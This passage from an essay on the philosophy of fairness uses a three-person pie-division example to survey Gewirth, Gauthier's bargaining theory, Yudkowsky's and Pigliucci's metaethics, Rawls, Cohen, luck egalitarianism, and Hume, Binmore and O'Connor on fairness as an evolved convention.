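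Much of the dispute is about how Gewirth gets from needing freedom to having a right to it. In *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?*, he defends this step by considering an agent who denies that other people ought to leave her freedom alone. She must then accept that they may interfere with it, and so that it is permissible for her not to have it. This contradicts her earlier claim that she must have it.

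Bernard Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), replies that an agent can refuse to make any rule about the matter. People may reasonably take the law's silence as permission where there is a legal system, but without law, silence doesn't permit or forbid anything. Williams quotes the egoist Max Stirner on being attacked by a tiger: "I defend against him not my right, but myself". Stirner badly needs the tiger to stop, but he doesn't think the tiger is doing anything it ought not to do.

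Gewirth had anticipated an amoralist who won't use words like "ought" and "right". Suppose something threatens the amoralist's life and he can save himself only by doing X. If he is at all rational, he must accept that he ought to do X, in the prudential sense that his own interests require it. Gewirth infers that the amoralist must also accept "I ought to be free to do X", and therefore "Other people ought not to stop me from doing X".

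The inference from what an agent needs to what other people ought to do looks doubtful in ordinary cases. A striker in front of goal ought to shoot, and she can do so only if no defender gets in the way, but nobody concludes that the defenders ought to stay out of her way. Gewirth could answer that scoring is an optional purpose, while nobody can act at all without basic freedom. That difference shows that the striker needs freedom more than she needs a clear shot, but it doesn't give the defenders a reason to provide that freedom.

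*Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights* (Bauhn, 2024) discusses a similar objection from Hare. He argued that if I say other people prudentially ought to leave me alone, I must mean that this would be in their interest, not mine. Gewirth replied that Hare had misplaced the word "prudentially", which should describe the agent's reason for saying that other people ought to leave him alone. That explains why the agent says it, but the philosopher Christopher McMahon still found it mysterious how one person's needs could give other people a reason to protect them.

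The step from my having a right to every agent having it is easier to defend. Williams accepts it, because if being an agent is enough to give me a right, it must be enough to give any agent that right. Zaire might try to avoid this conclusion by claiming that he has the right because he is unusually clever. Gewirth answers that Zaire would then have to admit that he would lack the right if he were less clever. But the earlier steps are supposed to show that every agent must claim the right, clever or not, so Zaire would contradict himself.

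The result of this move depends on the kind of right we start with. Gewirth says that the right in step 6 is prudential because it rests on the agent's own needs. The philosophers E. J. Bond and James Sterba objected that generalizing a prudential claim gives only a prudential principle, that every agent has good reason to protect his own freedom and none has to respect anyone else's. That principle applies to everyone equally and is compatible with a war of all against all.

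Bauhn thinks these critics misunderstand prudence. A prudent person knows that her purposes may change, so she wants to protect her ability to pursue whatever she may want later. She therefore comes to see herself as a "generic agent", someone who needs what all agents need, and from that point of view she must grant the same rights to all agents. It is plausible that a prudent person would plan for changes in her purposes, but those purposes are still her own, and she can protect her ability to pursue them without granting other agents the same rights.

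Deryck Beyleveld, in *Williams' False Dilemma*, argues that Williams attacked a weaker argument than Gewirth's. Gewirth relies on the principle that an agent, Albert, ought to take the necessary means to his ends or give up those ends, not on the fact that Albert wants his freedom. Albert can't reject this principle if he understands what it is to act. He must therefore accept that he ought to defend his own freedom and well-being, unless he is willing to lose them. He must also accept that another agent, Brenda, ought to defend hers for the same reason. Beyleveld concludes that Albert must treat Brenda's will as the final authority over what happens to her person, and that he contradicts himself if he interferes with her against her will.

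This makes the argument stricter, but it still seems to have the same gap. Albert can agree that Brenda ought to defend herself without agreeing that he ought not to attack her, just as the striker can agree that the goalkeeper ought to dive. The argument succeeds if Brenda's authority over herself means that Albert must respect her decisions, but he hasn't yet accepted that she has that kind of authority.

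Williams has a more general explanation of why such arguments fail. When I ask whether strontium is a metal, it doesn't matter who is asking. What I should believe on the evidence is what anyone should believe on that evidence, and all true beliefs must be consistent with one another. When I ask what to do, the action will be mine and will come from my desires. I can step back and examine those desires, but they are still mine, and thinking this way doesn't commit me to a plan that fits everyone else's. A person who ignores good evidence about strontium is failing at what he is trying to do, whereas Zaire is not failing at his aim of getting pie.

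Even a successful version of Gewirth's argument would leave much of fairness undecided. If all three walkers have eaten well, none of them needs the pie to act, so Zaire could take half without seriously depriving anyone of freedom or well-being.

### Gauthier's bargain

The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier tried to give amoralists reasons of a kind they already accept. According to Margaret Moore in *Gauthier's Contractarian Morality*, the central aim of his *Morals by Agreement* (1986) is to derive morality from the choices of rational people who pursue their own interests and take no interest in each other's. Gauthier writes that he starts from "the non-moral premises of rational choice".

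Such people can often do better by cooperating, but they must agree on how to divide the gains. Each has a disagreement point, which is what that person gets if bargaining fails. *Morals by Agreement (Part 4)* (2010), a blog post about the book, summarizes Gauthier's rule for reaching agreement. Everyone begins by claiming the most they could possibly get. They then choose the division in which the largest relative concession is as small as possible, where

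relative concession = (most one could get − what one gets) ÷ (most one could get − disagreement payoff)

A person's relative concession is 0 if she gets everything she could and 1 if she gets no more than she would without an agreement.

Suppose A and B are deciding how to share a workshop for 30 days. A would earn 600 coins if he had it for the whole time, and B would earn 300. If they don't agree, the workshop stays locked and both get 0. They can divide the time in any proportion, so if A gets *a* coins, B gets 300 − *a*/2.

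A's relative concession is (600 − *a*)/600, and B's is (*a*/2)/300, or *a*/600. As A gets more, his concession shrinks and B's grows, so the larger concession is smallest when the two are equal. Then 600 − *a* = *a*, so A gets 300 coins and B gets 150. Each has conceded half of what was possible and has the workshop for 15 days.

B might prefer equal incomes. A and B could earn 200 each if A had the workshop for 10 days and B had it for 20, but A's relative concession would then be 2/3 and B's only 1/3. Gauthier thought that a rational person wouldn't expect someone else to make a larger relative concession than she would have to make herself.

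The same rule divides the pie into thirds if each of the three could get at most the whole pie and nobody gets any without an agreement. Zaire's hunger doesn't change his share, because if he gets twice as much satisfaction from each bite, the top and bottom of his fraction both double. The rule therefore gives Yancy's answer without assuming that the three care about fairness.

But it does depend on the disagreement point. Suppose A already has a lease on the workshop for 10 of the 30 days, so he earns 200 coins even if they don't agree. B can now get at most 200, because A won't accept less than he already has. The rule gives A 400 coins and B 100. In general, if A can earn *d* coins without an agreement, he gets (600 + *d*)/2 and B gets (600 − *d*)/4.

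This may be reasonable if A paid for his lease. If he got it by threatening B, the result seems to reward the threat. Gauthier therefore held that nobody may bring to the bargain any advantage gained by making others worse off. He argued that victims would have no reason to keep an agreement that rewarded coercion. But a weak victim may have good reason to keep it if the alternative is worse. It is hard to see why a strong and selfish A should give up his advantage before the bargaining starts, unless he already cares about fairness.

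A may also break the agreement later by staying in the workshop after his 15 days. Gauthier replied that people benefit from being the sort who keep agreements with others who keep theirs, because people can often recognize cheats and will refuse to deal with them. How well this works depends on how easily others can tell that A would cheat. A gifted liar could have the benefits of a good reputation and still cheat when it suited him.

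The hardest cases involve people with nothing to offer. If A has a lease for all 30 days, he can earn 600 coins without B, and the formula leaves B with nothing. The same happens to anyone whose cooperation can't benefit the others, which may include infants, some people with severe disabilities, and animals. Gauthier accepted that a morality based on mutual advantage doesn't cover them. Someone might look after them out of affection, but they would have no claim to that care. The argument can therefore give a selfish person a reason to deal fairly with people he needs, but not with those he can safely ignore, whom he is most tempted to treat unfairly.

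Gauthier later changed his mind about what rationality requires. According to *Rational Deliberation*, a review of his selected writings in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his late essays reject the orthodox theory that a rational person always maximizes their own payoff. He wanted to replace it with a theory based on cooperation and Pareto-optimality. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody could be better off without somebody else being worse off. Suppose A and B would each gain by cheating, whatever the other did, but both would be worse off if both cheated than if neither did. Under the orthodox theory, it is rational for each of them to cheat. On Gauthier's later view, rational people in this position don't cheat.

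This deals with cheating by changing the definition of rationality. An amoralist who accepts the orthodox theory can ask why he should give it up. Telling him that cooperators do better together than cheats do together won't help, because he hopes to do better still by cheating cooperators. Pareto-optimality is also not enough to make a division fair, since every division of the workshop on the line between A and B is Pareto-optimal, including the one that gives A 600 coins and B nothing. Gauthier still needed a separate rule for dividing the gains, and he revised that rule too, so that it compared the parties' relative benefits.

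## Whether anything is fair independently of what people think

Yancy is a moral realist about fairness, which means he thinks some claims about it are true whatever anyone believes. He therefore doesn't have to show that Zaire is irrational. If Yancy is right, everyone could be wrong about what is fair, much as everyone was once wrong about the age of the earth.

### A society where nobody objects

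Yancy's best evidence is an imagined society where men sell women and nobody has yet objected. The first objection wouldn't change how the men treat the women. So if the society is unfair after the objection, it was unfair before it, and its unfairness can't consist in what its members think.

This is a good argument against the view that a society is fair whenever its members think it is. It doesn't prove realism, because other views also allow us to condemn the society. Someone who thinks that "unfair" only expresses the speaker's disapproval can disapprove of a society even if nobody in it does. Someone else may say that the society is unfair because the women would object if they understood their situation, but unfairness would then still depend on what people would think if they knew more.

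Some historical evidence supports this last view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025), the belief that some people are naturally inferior was everywhere for much of history, and people used it to justify slavery and the subjection of women. In the 1750s Jean-Jacques Rousseau accused its defenders of circular reasoning. They took existing inequalities as proof that people were unequal by nature, then used that supposed fact to defend the institutions that had made people unequal. Rousseau made an exception for women, whose lower position he thought reasonable. Mary Wollstonecraft replied in 1792 that women seemed weak because people raised them to be weak. If the women in Yancy's society accept their position because of a similar mistake, they might object once someone corrected it.

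The two views differ on a stranger case, in which everyone in the society knows that women can do whatever men can, and the women still approve of the sales. A realist can say the society is unfair. Someone who bases fairness on informed objections must either call it fair or deny that fully informed women could approve. Many people will side with the realist, though our intuitions about people so unlike us may not be very reliable.

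Xannon's question about where fairness could be, if not in minds, is harder for the realist to answer. In 1977 the Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie similarly objected that objective values would be utterly different from anything else in the universe, and that we would need a special faculty to perceive them. One reply is that many truths have no location. For example, 7 is a prime number, and that doesn't seem to depend on anyone's opinion.

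### Whether agreement can define fairness

Yudkowsky, who was asking what an artificial mind should aim at, developed this reply. In a sequel to the dialogue, he first argued that agreement can't be what makes a division fair. Suppose "fair" means "what everyone agrees is fair". To find out whether thirds are fair, Xannon has to ask whether everyone agrees that thirds are fair. But by the same definition, they would be agreeing that everyone agrees that thirds are fair, and so on without end, and no one ever has to look at the pie. Yudkowsky compared the definition to the sentence "This sentence is true", which isn't about anything. In *By Which It May Be Judged*, he made the same point with a nonsense word, "fzeem", defined as whatever everyone thinks is fzeem.

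One reader objected that we could define "red" as whatever everyone agrees is red, and that this would work better in daily life than a definition based on wavelengths. It would, but only because people can already recognize red things without the definition. If they had only the definition, they would have no way to decide whether something is red.

Another reader proposed that a deal is fair when everyone involved freely agrees to it. This isn't circular, since people can accept a deal without having an opinion about whether it is fair, but it has other problems. The women in Yancy's society go along with being sold, so we would need to explain why their agreement isn't free. The proposal also gives everyone a veto. If Zaire rejects every division that gives him less than the whole pie, no division that leaves the others anything can be fair.

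Yudkowsky concluded that "fair" must have some meaning before people can argue about what is fair. He thought this meaning included concern for what the others want and some kind of equal treatment. It follows that some demands are too great. In an early draft of the dialogue, Zaire was called Dennis and wanted the whole pie. Dennis may dispute the division, then the method for settling the dispute, then the method for choosing that method. Yudkowsky answers that giving everything to one party and nothing to the others is unfair at every level, so Dennis can't get the whole pie by moving the dispute to another level.

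This is persuasive about Dennis. It is less helpful for Zaire in the published version, who asks for half because he is hungry. Yudkowsky was surprised that some readers took that claim seriously, but hunger is at least something a person who cares about others would consider.

### Pinning fairness down like a number

Yudkowsky's *By Which It May Be Judged* compares the content of fairness to the axioms of arithmetic. One axiom holds that two different numbers never have the same successor. Mathematicians don't prove this axiom, but it is more than an order to believe something, because it helps specify what they are talking about. If both 3 and 7 came immediately before 8, we would be talking about something other than the counting numbers. Yudkowsky thinks the idea that three people with equal claims should get equal shares similarly helps specify what we mean by fairness.

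Yudkowsky uses this to answer a challenge from Terry Pratchett's novel *Hogfather*, in which Death tells his granddaughter to grind the universe to powder and find one atom of justice. If a table holds one heap of two apples and another of three, the product of the two numbers is 6, but nobody would find a 6 by grinding up the table. We compare the heaps to something that isn't a physical object, and he thinks we do the same when we judge a division unfair.

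Yudkowsky also argues that moral truths must be logical because no physical change could make them false. If someone found a stone tablet of morality and carved on it that killing babies is good, killing babies would still be wrong. He counts a truth as logical if we can't coherently picture a world where it is false. But this test also counts truths that don't seem to be logical. Many philosophers think that water could not have been anything other than H₂O, yet chemists had to discover that by experiment. So even if nothing could make it right to kill babies, it doesn't follow that logic makes it wrong.

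In *LessWrong on morality and logic*, a reply to Yudkowsky, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci (2013) agrees about the pie but denies that morality is logic "all the way down". Logic needs axioms, and he thinks the axioms of morality come from human nature. Yudkowsky says that life and consciousness are better than paperclips, but Pigliucci argues that this doesn't follow from logic or physics. In his view, social animals like us value such things because of our biology.

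A commenter on Pigliucci's blog suspected that Pigliucci and Yudkowsky disagreed less than it seemed, since Yudkowsky could accept that biology explains why we care about fairness instead of paperclips. But they would still differ if human nature changed and everybody came to love giving all the food to the tallest person. Yudkowsky would say that fairness had stayed the same and people had stopped caring about it. For Pigliucci, the axioms would have changed, so it is hard to see how he could say that the new people were mistaken about anything, which means that only Yudkowsky's answer gives Yancy what he wants.

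Pigliucci also discusses an objection by Wei Dai, another LessWrong writer, that moral reasoning has nothing like mathematical proofs or a reliable way to check them. Pigliucci replies that logic includes inductive and probabilistic reasoning, which don't offer such proofs either. This may preserve the idea that moral reasoning is a form of logic, but it weakens the comparison with numbers, and nobody has written down axioms for fairness from which we could calculate a just tax rate.

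### Which equality, and why use it

Even in the pie example, different people could mean different things by "fair". Suppose the pie weighs 1,200 grams. Xannon and Yancy weigh 60 kilograms each and have missed one meal, while Zaire weighs 80 kilograms and has missed two.

| Divide equally by | Xannon | Yancy | Zaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 400 g | 400 g | 400 g |
| Kilogram of body weight | 360 g | 360 g | 480 g |
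| Missed meal | 300 g | 300 g | 600 g |

All three rules are symmetrical, so Yancy's claim that fairness is symmetry doesn't give us a way to choose between them. None of the rules mentions anyone by name, and if Yancy and Zaire swapped bodies and appetites, they would swap shares too. Symmetry requires equal thirds only if the three people are alike in everything that matters. Yudkowsky assumes that they are, and equal thirds then follow, but the assumption leaves out what Zaire and Yancy were arguing about.

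Yudkowsky could say that someone who divides a pie by body weight is using the word "fair" for a different concept. Mathematicians similarly study both Euclidean and non-Euclidean geometries, and there are objective truths about each. But then there are also objective truths about both fairness-by-person and fairness-by-weight, and these don't settle which one to use when dividing the pie. As one reader observed, nobody gains power over anyone by calling a geometry "Euclidean", but people who call a division "fair" usually imply that others ought to accept it.

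A second problem is that defining a concept doesn't give anyone a reason to use it. Yudkowsky imagines an agent, Clippy, that cares only about making paperclips. Clippy can understand fairness and reason without error, but fairness plays no part in its decisions. Yudkowsky still says fairness is better than paperclips, because "better" refers to the things we value, such as life, happiness and just distribution. Clippy uses a different standard, which ranks paperclips first.

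This still counts as realism under the definition above, because the truth about what is fair doesn't change with anyone's opinion. But many realists also want it to be true that Zaire ought to care about fairness, in a sense of "ought" that he can't escape by adopting another standard. Yudkowsky's comparison with numbers doesn't show that there is such an "ought".

### Rawls's original position

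Constructivists try to avoid the choice between actual opinions and independent moral facts. They hold that principles are valid because a suitable procedure of choice would yield them. The best-known procedure is the original position, which Rawls described in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Pogge, in *John Rawls his Life and Theory of Justice*, summarizes the basic idea as designing a society's rules by a public standard that self-interested representatives of its citizens would accept without knowing whom they represented. It works as follows:

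1. The task is to choose principles for the basic institutions of a society, such as its constitution and its economy.
2. Imagine a group of parties who each represent one citizen. Each tries to do as well as possible for that citizen and takes no interest in how the others fare.
3. A "veil of ignorance" prevents the parties from knowing their citizen's sex, race, class, talents, religion or goals in life. They do know general facts about psychology and economics, and that there isn't enough of everything to go round.
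4. Since they don't know their citizen's goals, they try to secure things that are useful for almost any goal, including rights, opportunities, income and the social conditions for self-respect.
5. They compare a short list of principles and must agree unanimously. No one can hold out for a special advantage, because no one knows what would be to their advantage.
6. The principles they would choose are the principles of justice.

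Rawls thought the parties would choose equal basic liberties and allow economic inequalities only under strict conditions. They would surely worry about Yancy's society, since any of them might represent a woman. But their choice depends on how they deal with that risk. Suppose half the people in Yancy's society are men, whose lives are each worth 100 units to them, and half are women, whose lives are each worth 5 to them. In an equal society, every life would be worth 40. A party who tries to make the worst outcome as good as possible prefers the equal society, because 40 is more than 5. A party who treats each position as equally likely and goes by the average prefers Yancy's society, because its average is (100 + 5) ÷ 2 = 52.5, which is more than 40.

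Rawls argued that the parties should be cautious, because they can't estimate the probabilities and some outcomes would be intolerable. The economist John Harsanyi thought they should maximize average welfare. Rawls also allowed us to redesign the original position if it led to principles we couldn't accept after careful thought. That seems sensible, but it means our conviction that slavery is unjust is partly an input to the theory.

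The veil of ignorance also depends on a prior judgment about fairness. Rawls included it because he thought it unfair for people to shape the rules to suit their own advantages. Gauthier's bargainers, by contrast, knew what they had to offer, and they could leave a person with nothing. Rawls called his theory "justice as fairness" because the parties choose under fair conditions, so he had to decide what made those conditions fair before the procedure could begin.

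### Political, not metaphysical

Rawls drew that content from ideas he found in the public culture of constitutional democracies, above all that citizens are free and equal and that society should be a fair system of cooperation between them. In 1971 many readers took him to be describing justice for all societies at all times, but in *Justice As Fairness*, Rawls (1985) said that he wanted to avoid claims to universal truth and claims about the essential nature of persons.

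Rawls's reason was practical. Citizens of a democracy will keep disagreeing about religion and philosophy. If their shared principles depended on one controversial doctrine, everyone who rejected the doctrine would have reason to reject the principles. So Rawls extended toleration to philosophy. A Catholic may accept equal liberty because God made everyone, and an atheist because people can direct their own lives, so they can live under the same principles without settling which of them is right.

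Critics complained that the veil of ignorance assumed a strange self with no body, history or attachments. Rawls replied that the original position is only a way of representing fair conditions. He argued that reasoning as if you were in it doesn't commit you to a theory of the self, just as playing Monopoly doesn't commit you to being a landlord.

Rawls neither asserts nor denies moral realism here. This position is attractive to citizens who already think of each other as free and equal, but it is of little use in Yancy's argument. The men in Yancy's society don't share that idea, so Rawls's starting point gives them no reason to change. We can still use his principles to judge their society unjust, but if the men ask why those principles are the right ones, Rawls deliberately doesn't answer in the political version of his theory.

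### Cohen on facts and principles

The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that Rawls's principles of justice can't be fundamental. The parties in Rawls's thought experiment choose them partly because of general facts about people, and might choose others if those facts were different.

*Cohen on Rescuing Justice from the Facts (ch.6)* (2009), an online discussion, sets out the steps of the argument. Suppose we accept a principle only because certain facts hold. Something must explain why those facts matter, and the explanation will include a more general principle that doesn't depend on them. If that principle depends on other facts, we can ask why those facts matter too. Eventually we reach a principle that depends on no facts.

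Cohen gave the example of someone who says we should keep promises because people can't carry out their projects if others break their word. That fact supports keeping promises only if we should help people to carry out their projects. This second principle would still hold even if promises turned out to be useless. It may rest on another fact, perhaps that people need projects to be happy, but then it also rests on a further principle about happiness. Cohen thought that nobody has an endless series of such principles.

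Cohen's argument also applies to facts about what people think. Suppose Xannon tells Zaire to accept a third because everyone around here accepts equal shares. He then needs a reason why their acceptance matters, perhaps that following accepted rules keeps the peace and that we ought to keep the peace. If Cohen is right, the principle his reasons end with can't depend on people accepting it. Xannon can avoid this only by describing what people accept without telling Zaire to go along with it.

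Cohen's argument doesn't prove Yancy right, though. It is about how a person's principles support one another, and Cohen took no position on whether any of them is objectively true. If a man's only ultimate principle is to get as much pie as possible, that principle also depends on no facts. In *Cohen on facts and principles*, Bertram (2003) at first saw the argument as a threat to naturalism, roughly the view that morality is part of the natural world. He then decided that it was a threat only when combined with further commitments.

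Several critics deny that the argument refutes Rawls. Mandle (2003) claims in *Cohen and Rawlsian Constructivism* that Rawls never held the view Cohen attacks. The design of the original position suggests that Mandle may have a point. The parties use facts to choose principles, but they don't choose the idea that citizens are free and equal, which explains the veil of ignorance, or infer it from economics. According to *On the meta-ethical status of constructivism*, Cohen and the constructivists are also answering different questions. Cohen's thesis is about the logical structure of principles, while constructivists ask how to justify principles without assuming objective moral facts. To refute them, Cohen would have to take a side on whether such facts exist.

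*How Insensitive* raises another objection, that we can make any principle independent of the facts by a trivial change of wording. "They are hungry, so we should feed them" becomes "If they are hungry, we should feed them", which can be true even when nobody is hungry. But the new sentence doesn't explain why hunger matters. This objection is fair against principles of that form, but less damaging to the promise example, where the principle about people's projects does explain something.

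Cohen's conclusion is also weaker than it may look. Johannsen, in *On the Theoretical Significance of G.A. Cohen's Fact-Insensitivity Thesis*, points out that even if all fundamental principles are independent of facts, a principle that is independent of facts may not be fundamental. "Divide a pie equally among people with equal claims" might hold whatever the facts are and still need support from a more fundamental principle.

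### Whether bad luck is unfair

If fairness doesn't depend on what people think, it might not depend on what they do either. Suppose Emil is born with a condition that will prevent him from ever walking, and Flora is born healthy. Nobody caused the difference. People often say that life has been unfair to Emil, but they may not mean it literally.

Rawls thought that nobody deserves their natural talents or their starting place in society, but he wrote in *A Theory of Justice* that the natural distribution "is neither just nor unjust". He thought justice applies to how institutions deal with that distribution. If Emil can't climb stairs and his town puts its only school at the top of a long staircase, he has a complaint against the town but not against nature.

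The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Mirage of Social Justice* (1976) that only human conduct can be just or unjust, and that we can apply these words to a state of affairs only if someone is responsible for bringing it about or allowing it. He applied this to markets, where nobody decides that a singer should earn a hundred times as much as a nurse. Their incomes result from the choices of millions of people who had no such aim. Hayek thought that as long as everyone followed just rules, the result could be unfortunate for the nurse but not unjust.

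The word "allowing" is the weak point in Hayek's argument. A parliament can't predict what each person will earn, but it knows roughly what kinds of inequality its laws produce, and it can change those laws. A decision not to change them is human conduct. Hayek accepted a guaranteed minimum income for people who could not support themselves in the market, though he didn't base it on social justice. He also thought that he and Rawls differed more in words than in substance, which is surprising, since Rawls judged economic institutions largely by how they distribute income and opportunity.

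Luck egalitarians, including Cohen, think it unfair for some people to be worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own. They often use Ronald Dworkin's distinction between brute luck, which people could not have avoided by their choices, and option luck, which results from a gamble they chose to take. Emil's condition is bad brute luck. If Flora loses her savings at a casino, that is bad option luck, and on this view she has no complaint. Luck egalitarians would consider Emil's disadvantage unfair before the town builds anything, and even if nobody could ever help him.

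Not all egalitarians agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes those who want people to have equal shares of some good from relational egalitarians, who want people to live together as equals, without domination or hierarchy. A relational egalitarian would mainly ask whether others look down on Emil or shut him out, not whether nature gave him less than Flora.

If fairness means giving people their proper treatment relative to one another, Emil's condition isn't itself unfair, because nobody has treated him in any way. It becomes a matter of fairness once others decide how to respond. A luck egalitarian can object that the town should help Emil because his disadvantage is already unfair. But perhaps the town should help him just because he needs help, a reason that would hold even if everyone else needed help too.

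To separate need from comparison, suppose Flora and Emil are both healthy and content, but Flora was born with a beautiful voice and Emil can't sing. Emil is worse off in one respect through no fault of his own, yet many people would hesitate to call this unfair. Those who do call it unfair can't be appealing to need, since Emil has a good life. They must think the inequality itself matters, even though nobody caused it.

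## Fairness as a social convention

People may hesitate over Emil's voice partly because nobody has ever had to divide singing voices. People do have to divide food, work and money, and they quarrel if they can't agree how. A group can avoid these quarrels with a convention, a pattern of behaviour that each person has reason to follow because the others follow it. Driving on the left in Britain is an example. Xannon could say that fairness is also a convention, and that no fact beyond the convention determines what is fair.

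### Hume on justice

David Hume gave the classic version of this view in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), where he distinguished natural virtues from artificial ones. Kindness to children is natural, because people feel it without instruction and each kind act does some good by itself. Justice, by which Hume mostly meant respecting property and keeping promises, is artificial. Suppose a poor man repays a loan to a rich miser he has no affection for, and the money would have done more good if he had kept it. The benefit comes from the general practice of repaying loans, without which nobody would lend.

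Hume thought that social conventions could begin without any agreement. Two men in a rowing boat pull together although neither has promised to, since each would waste his effort if the other stopped. People learn to leave each other's possessions alone in a similar way. At first they do it out of self-interest. They come to approve of it morally later, when they sympathise with victims of thefts that don't affect them.

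Hume called justice artificial but denied that it was arbitrary. He thought that people with limited generosity and scarce goods would need some rules of justice. But his rules mostly protect what people already have, and none of the three walkers had the pie before the others. A theory of fair shares also has to explain why people settle on one division instead of another.

### Binmore on sharing food

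The economist Ken Binmore (2007), in *The Origins of Fair Play*, takes Hume as his hero and tries to fill this gap with game theory. He begins with vampire bats, which in effect insure each other against hunger. A bat that doesn't feed for about sixty hours is likely to die, so a hungry bat begs from a roostmate, which sometimes regurgitates blood for it. Even unrelated bats do this, but a bat is much more likely to help one that has helped it before.

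People can do the same. Suppose Adam and Eve forage separately, and on most days one of them comes home with six portions of food and the other with none. The sixth portion does little for the person who found it, but it might keep the other alive. Each would still prefer to receive food on bad days and keep everything on good ones.

People share because they expect to meet again. Binmore quotes Hume on this point: "I learn to do service to another, without bearing him any real kindness". In one of Binmore's examples, Adam and Eve each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 3 and the other gets 0. When they meet only once, each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. But if they meet every day and Eve stops cooperating once Adam has cheated, he gains 1 on the first day and loses 1 on every day after that. He will therefore cooperate if he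 is patient and Eve can see what he does.

Cooperation of this kind is a Nash equilibrium, which means that nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. The folk theorem shows that repeated games usually have many equilibria. Adam and Eve could each give away three of their six portions on good days. Or Eve could give three and Adam only one, as long as she is still better off than she would be without sharing. Both arrangements are equilibria, so neither needs a police force.

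Adam and Eve therefore need a way to choose among these arrangements, and Binmore thinks fairness evolved for this purpose. He compares it to the rule of the road, where having everyone drive on the same side matters more than which side they choose.

Binmore also has a theory about how people work out what is fair. When Adam and Eve settle on a rule for sharing, neither knows who will be lucky tomorrow, so both have to consider how the rule would treat them if they were unlucky. This resembles Rawls's original position, except that their ignorance is real. Binmore guesses that people later extended this reasoning by imagining themselves as another person instead of as their own unlucky future self. He thinks all working norms of fairness share this structure, much as he thinks all human languages share a deep grammar.

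The structure doesn't fix anybody's share. People also need a standard for comparing one person's gains with another's, and Binmore thinks they pick this up by imitating those around them. He expresses the standard as a number for each person, called a social index. Where nobody outside the group enforces the bargain, he expects people to regard a division as fair when

A's gain ÷ B's gain = A's social index ÷ B's social index

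This has the same form as Aristotle's proportion, with local custom in place of merit. If custom gives men an index of 2 and women an index of 1, men get twice as much pie, as in Yancy's imagined society.

The economist Robert Sugden, who replied to Binmore's lecture, accepted the appeal to Hume but doubted the appeal to Rawls. When two drivers meet at a crossroads, whoever arrived first usually goes first. Sugden follows this rule because he has learned that other drivers follow it, and he thinks it spread because it is easy to learn and use. He would call it unfair if somebody pushed in, even though he follows the rule without imagining being the other driver or comparing his needs with theirs.

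Binmore replied that most social norms develop as Sugden describes, but that fairness norms are special. The crossroads example seems to support Sugden's account, since habit is enough to explain what drivers do. Binmore's account may better explain situations where people have no habit to follow, such as finding a pie in a forest, but he would need evidence that people in those situations reason as if they might have been someone else.

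### Demanding a share

A simple game shows why equal division might be a common convention even among people who care only about themselves. In the Nash demand game, named after the mathematician John Nash, two players each demand a share of something without knowing what the other will demand. If the demands add up to no more than the whole, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise, in the simplest version, both get nothing. Suppose the only possible demands are 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3 of a pie. A player then gets:

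| Player's demand | Other demands 1/3 | Other demands 1/2 | Other demands 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the members of a large population meet in random pairs and gradually copy whatever has worked best. If everyone demands half, everyone gets half. A newcomer who demands 1/3 gets only 1/3, and one who demands 2/3 gets nothing, so neither demand spreads.

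A population in which half the people demand 1/3 and half demand 2/3 is also stable. The modest players always get 1/3. The greedy ones get 2/3 half the time, when they meet a modest player, and nothing otherwise, so they average 1/3 too. If greedy players became more common, they would meet each other more often and do worse than the modest ones, so their numbers would fall. A newcomer who demands half gets 1/2 from modest players and nothing from greedy ones, an average of 1/4, so demanding half wouldn't spread.

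This population wastes a third of its pie, and no player can fix this alone. Two modest players leave a third of the pie uneaten, and two greedy players lose all of it.

Which state a population reaches depends on where it starts. Suppose the players are split equally among demands of 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3. Those who demand 1/3 or 1/2 then average 1/3, while those who demand 2/3 average only 2/9. As those who demand 2/3 become rarer, demanding half becomes the best choice, and it spreads until everybody does it. Torsell's *Egalitarianism and Evolution* reports that the philosopher Brian Skyrms simulated such populations on a computer and found that the state in which everyone demands half evolves from more starting points than the other states do. Torsell adds that if players learn during their lifetimes, those who dislike inequality can drive out those who care only about their own share.

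These models explain how equal division could become common without anyone caring about fairness. They depend on the assumption that the players cannot tell each other apart, which is false of most societies.

### Visible groups and unequal customs

The philosopher Cailin O'Connor, in *If Evolution Favours Fairness, Why Does Inequality Persist?*, considers what happens when players can tell which group others belong to. Suppose some players wear green coats and others wear brown ones, and whenever a green meets a brown, the green demands 2/3 of the pie and the brown demands 1/3. Their demands always add up to the whole pie. A brown who demanded half would get nothing, and a green who demanded half would give up 1/6 of the pie.

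The players can use coats to decide which demand to make, even though coats have nothing to do with who should get pie. Equal shares were special in the earlier game because no other pair of demands let identical players divide the whole pie every time. Once players can see who belongs to which group, unequal shares can also divide the whole pie every time. According to O'Connor, economists have found that unequal bargaining between groups regularly emerges in such models. She thinks this helps explain some real discrimination, as in experiments where car sellers quoted higher opening prices to women than to men, and to people of colour than to white people.

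O'Connor and her colleague Justin Bruner then asked how power affects which group gets the larger share. In one model, a group has a better disagreement point, meaning that its members get more if bargaining fails. That group is more likely to end up with the larger share, even though people in the model only learn from experience rather than deliberately taking the advantage into account, as Gauthier's rational bargainers would.

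A small calculation, not taken from O'Connor, suggests why. Suppose no custom exists yet, so a green meets browns who demand 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3 of the pie equally often. If failed bargains leave the green with nothing, it averages 12/36 of the pie by demanding either 1/3 or 1/2, and only 8/36 by demanding 2/3. If a failed bargain instead leaves the green with something worth 1/4 of the pie, it averages 12/36 by demanding 1/3, 15/36 by demanding 1/2 and 14/36 by demanding 2/3. Demanding 2/3 goes from clearly the worst choice to nearly the best, so greens will be slower to give it up, and browns who keep meeting that demand will learn to ask for less.

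O'Connor and Bruner got similar results when one group had more income from other sources or a better alternative to bargaining. O'Connor gives the example of a couple dividing the housework. If women can earn only low wages outside the home, they lose more when the arrangement breaks down, so a custom in which they do more of the housework is more likely to develop. That custom may leave them with less time for paid work, which weakens their position further.

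### Fairness and bargaining power

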